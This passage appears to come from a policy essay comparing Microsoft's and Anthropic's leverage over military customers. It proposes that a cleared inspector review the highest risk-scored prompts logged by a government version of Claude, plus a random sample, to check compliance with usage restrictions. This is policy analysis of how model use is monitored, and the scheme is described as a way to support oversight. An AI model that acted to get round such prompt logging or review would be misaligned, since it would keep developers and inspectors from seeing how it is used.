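Microsoft was in a stronger position than Anthropic partly because it ran the servers, so it could switch off a subscription without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic had handed over a model that it could no longer reach. Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't order US agencies and contractors to drop Microsoft, as the US government did with Anthropic.

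Neither company had enough evidence to find a breach on its own. The public records laws that exposed many police searches generally exempt classified military records. So an outsider's best source is an insider who is willing to talk, as in the Unit 8200 case.

A government that wanted to show it was following a developer's restrictions could let an inspector with a security clearance check for violations. The government version of Claude already recorded risk scores for prompts, so the inspector could review the highest-scoring prompts along with a random sample. The developer would need to know only how many prompts the inspector checked and how many broke the rules, so the military could keep its operations secret. The inspector shouldn't report to the officials who use the model or to those who negotiate its contract. The military would have to agree to the arrangement before the developer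 handed over the model.
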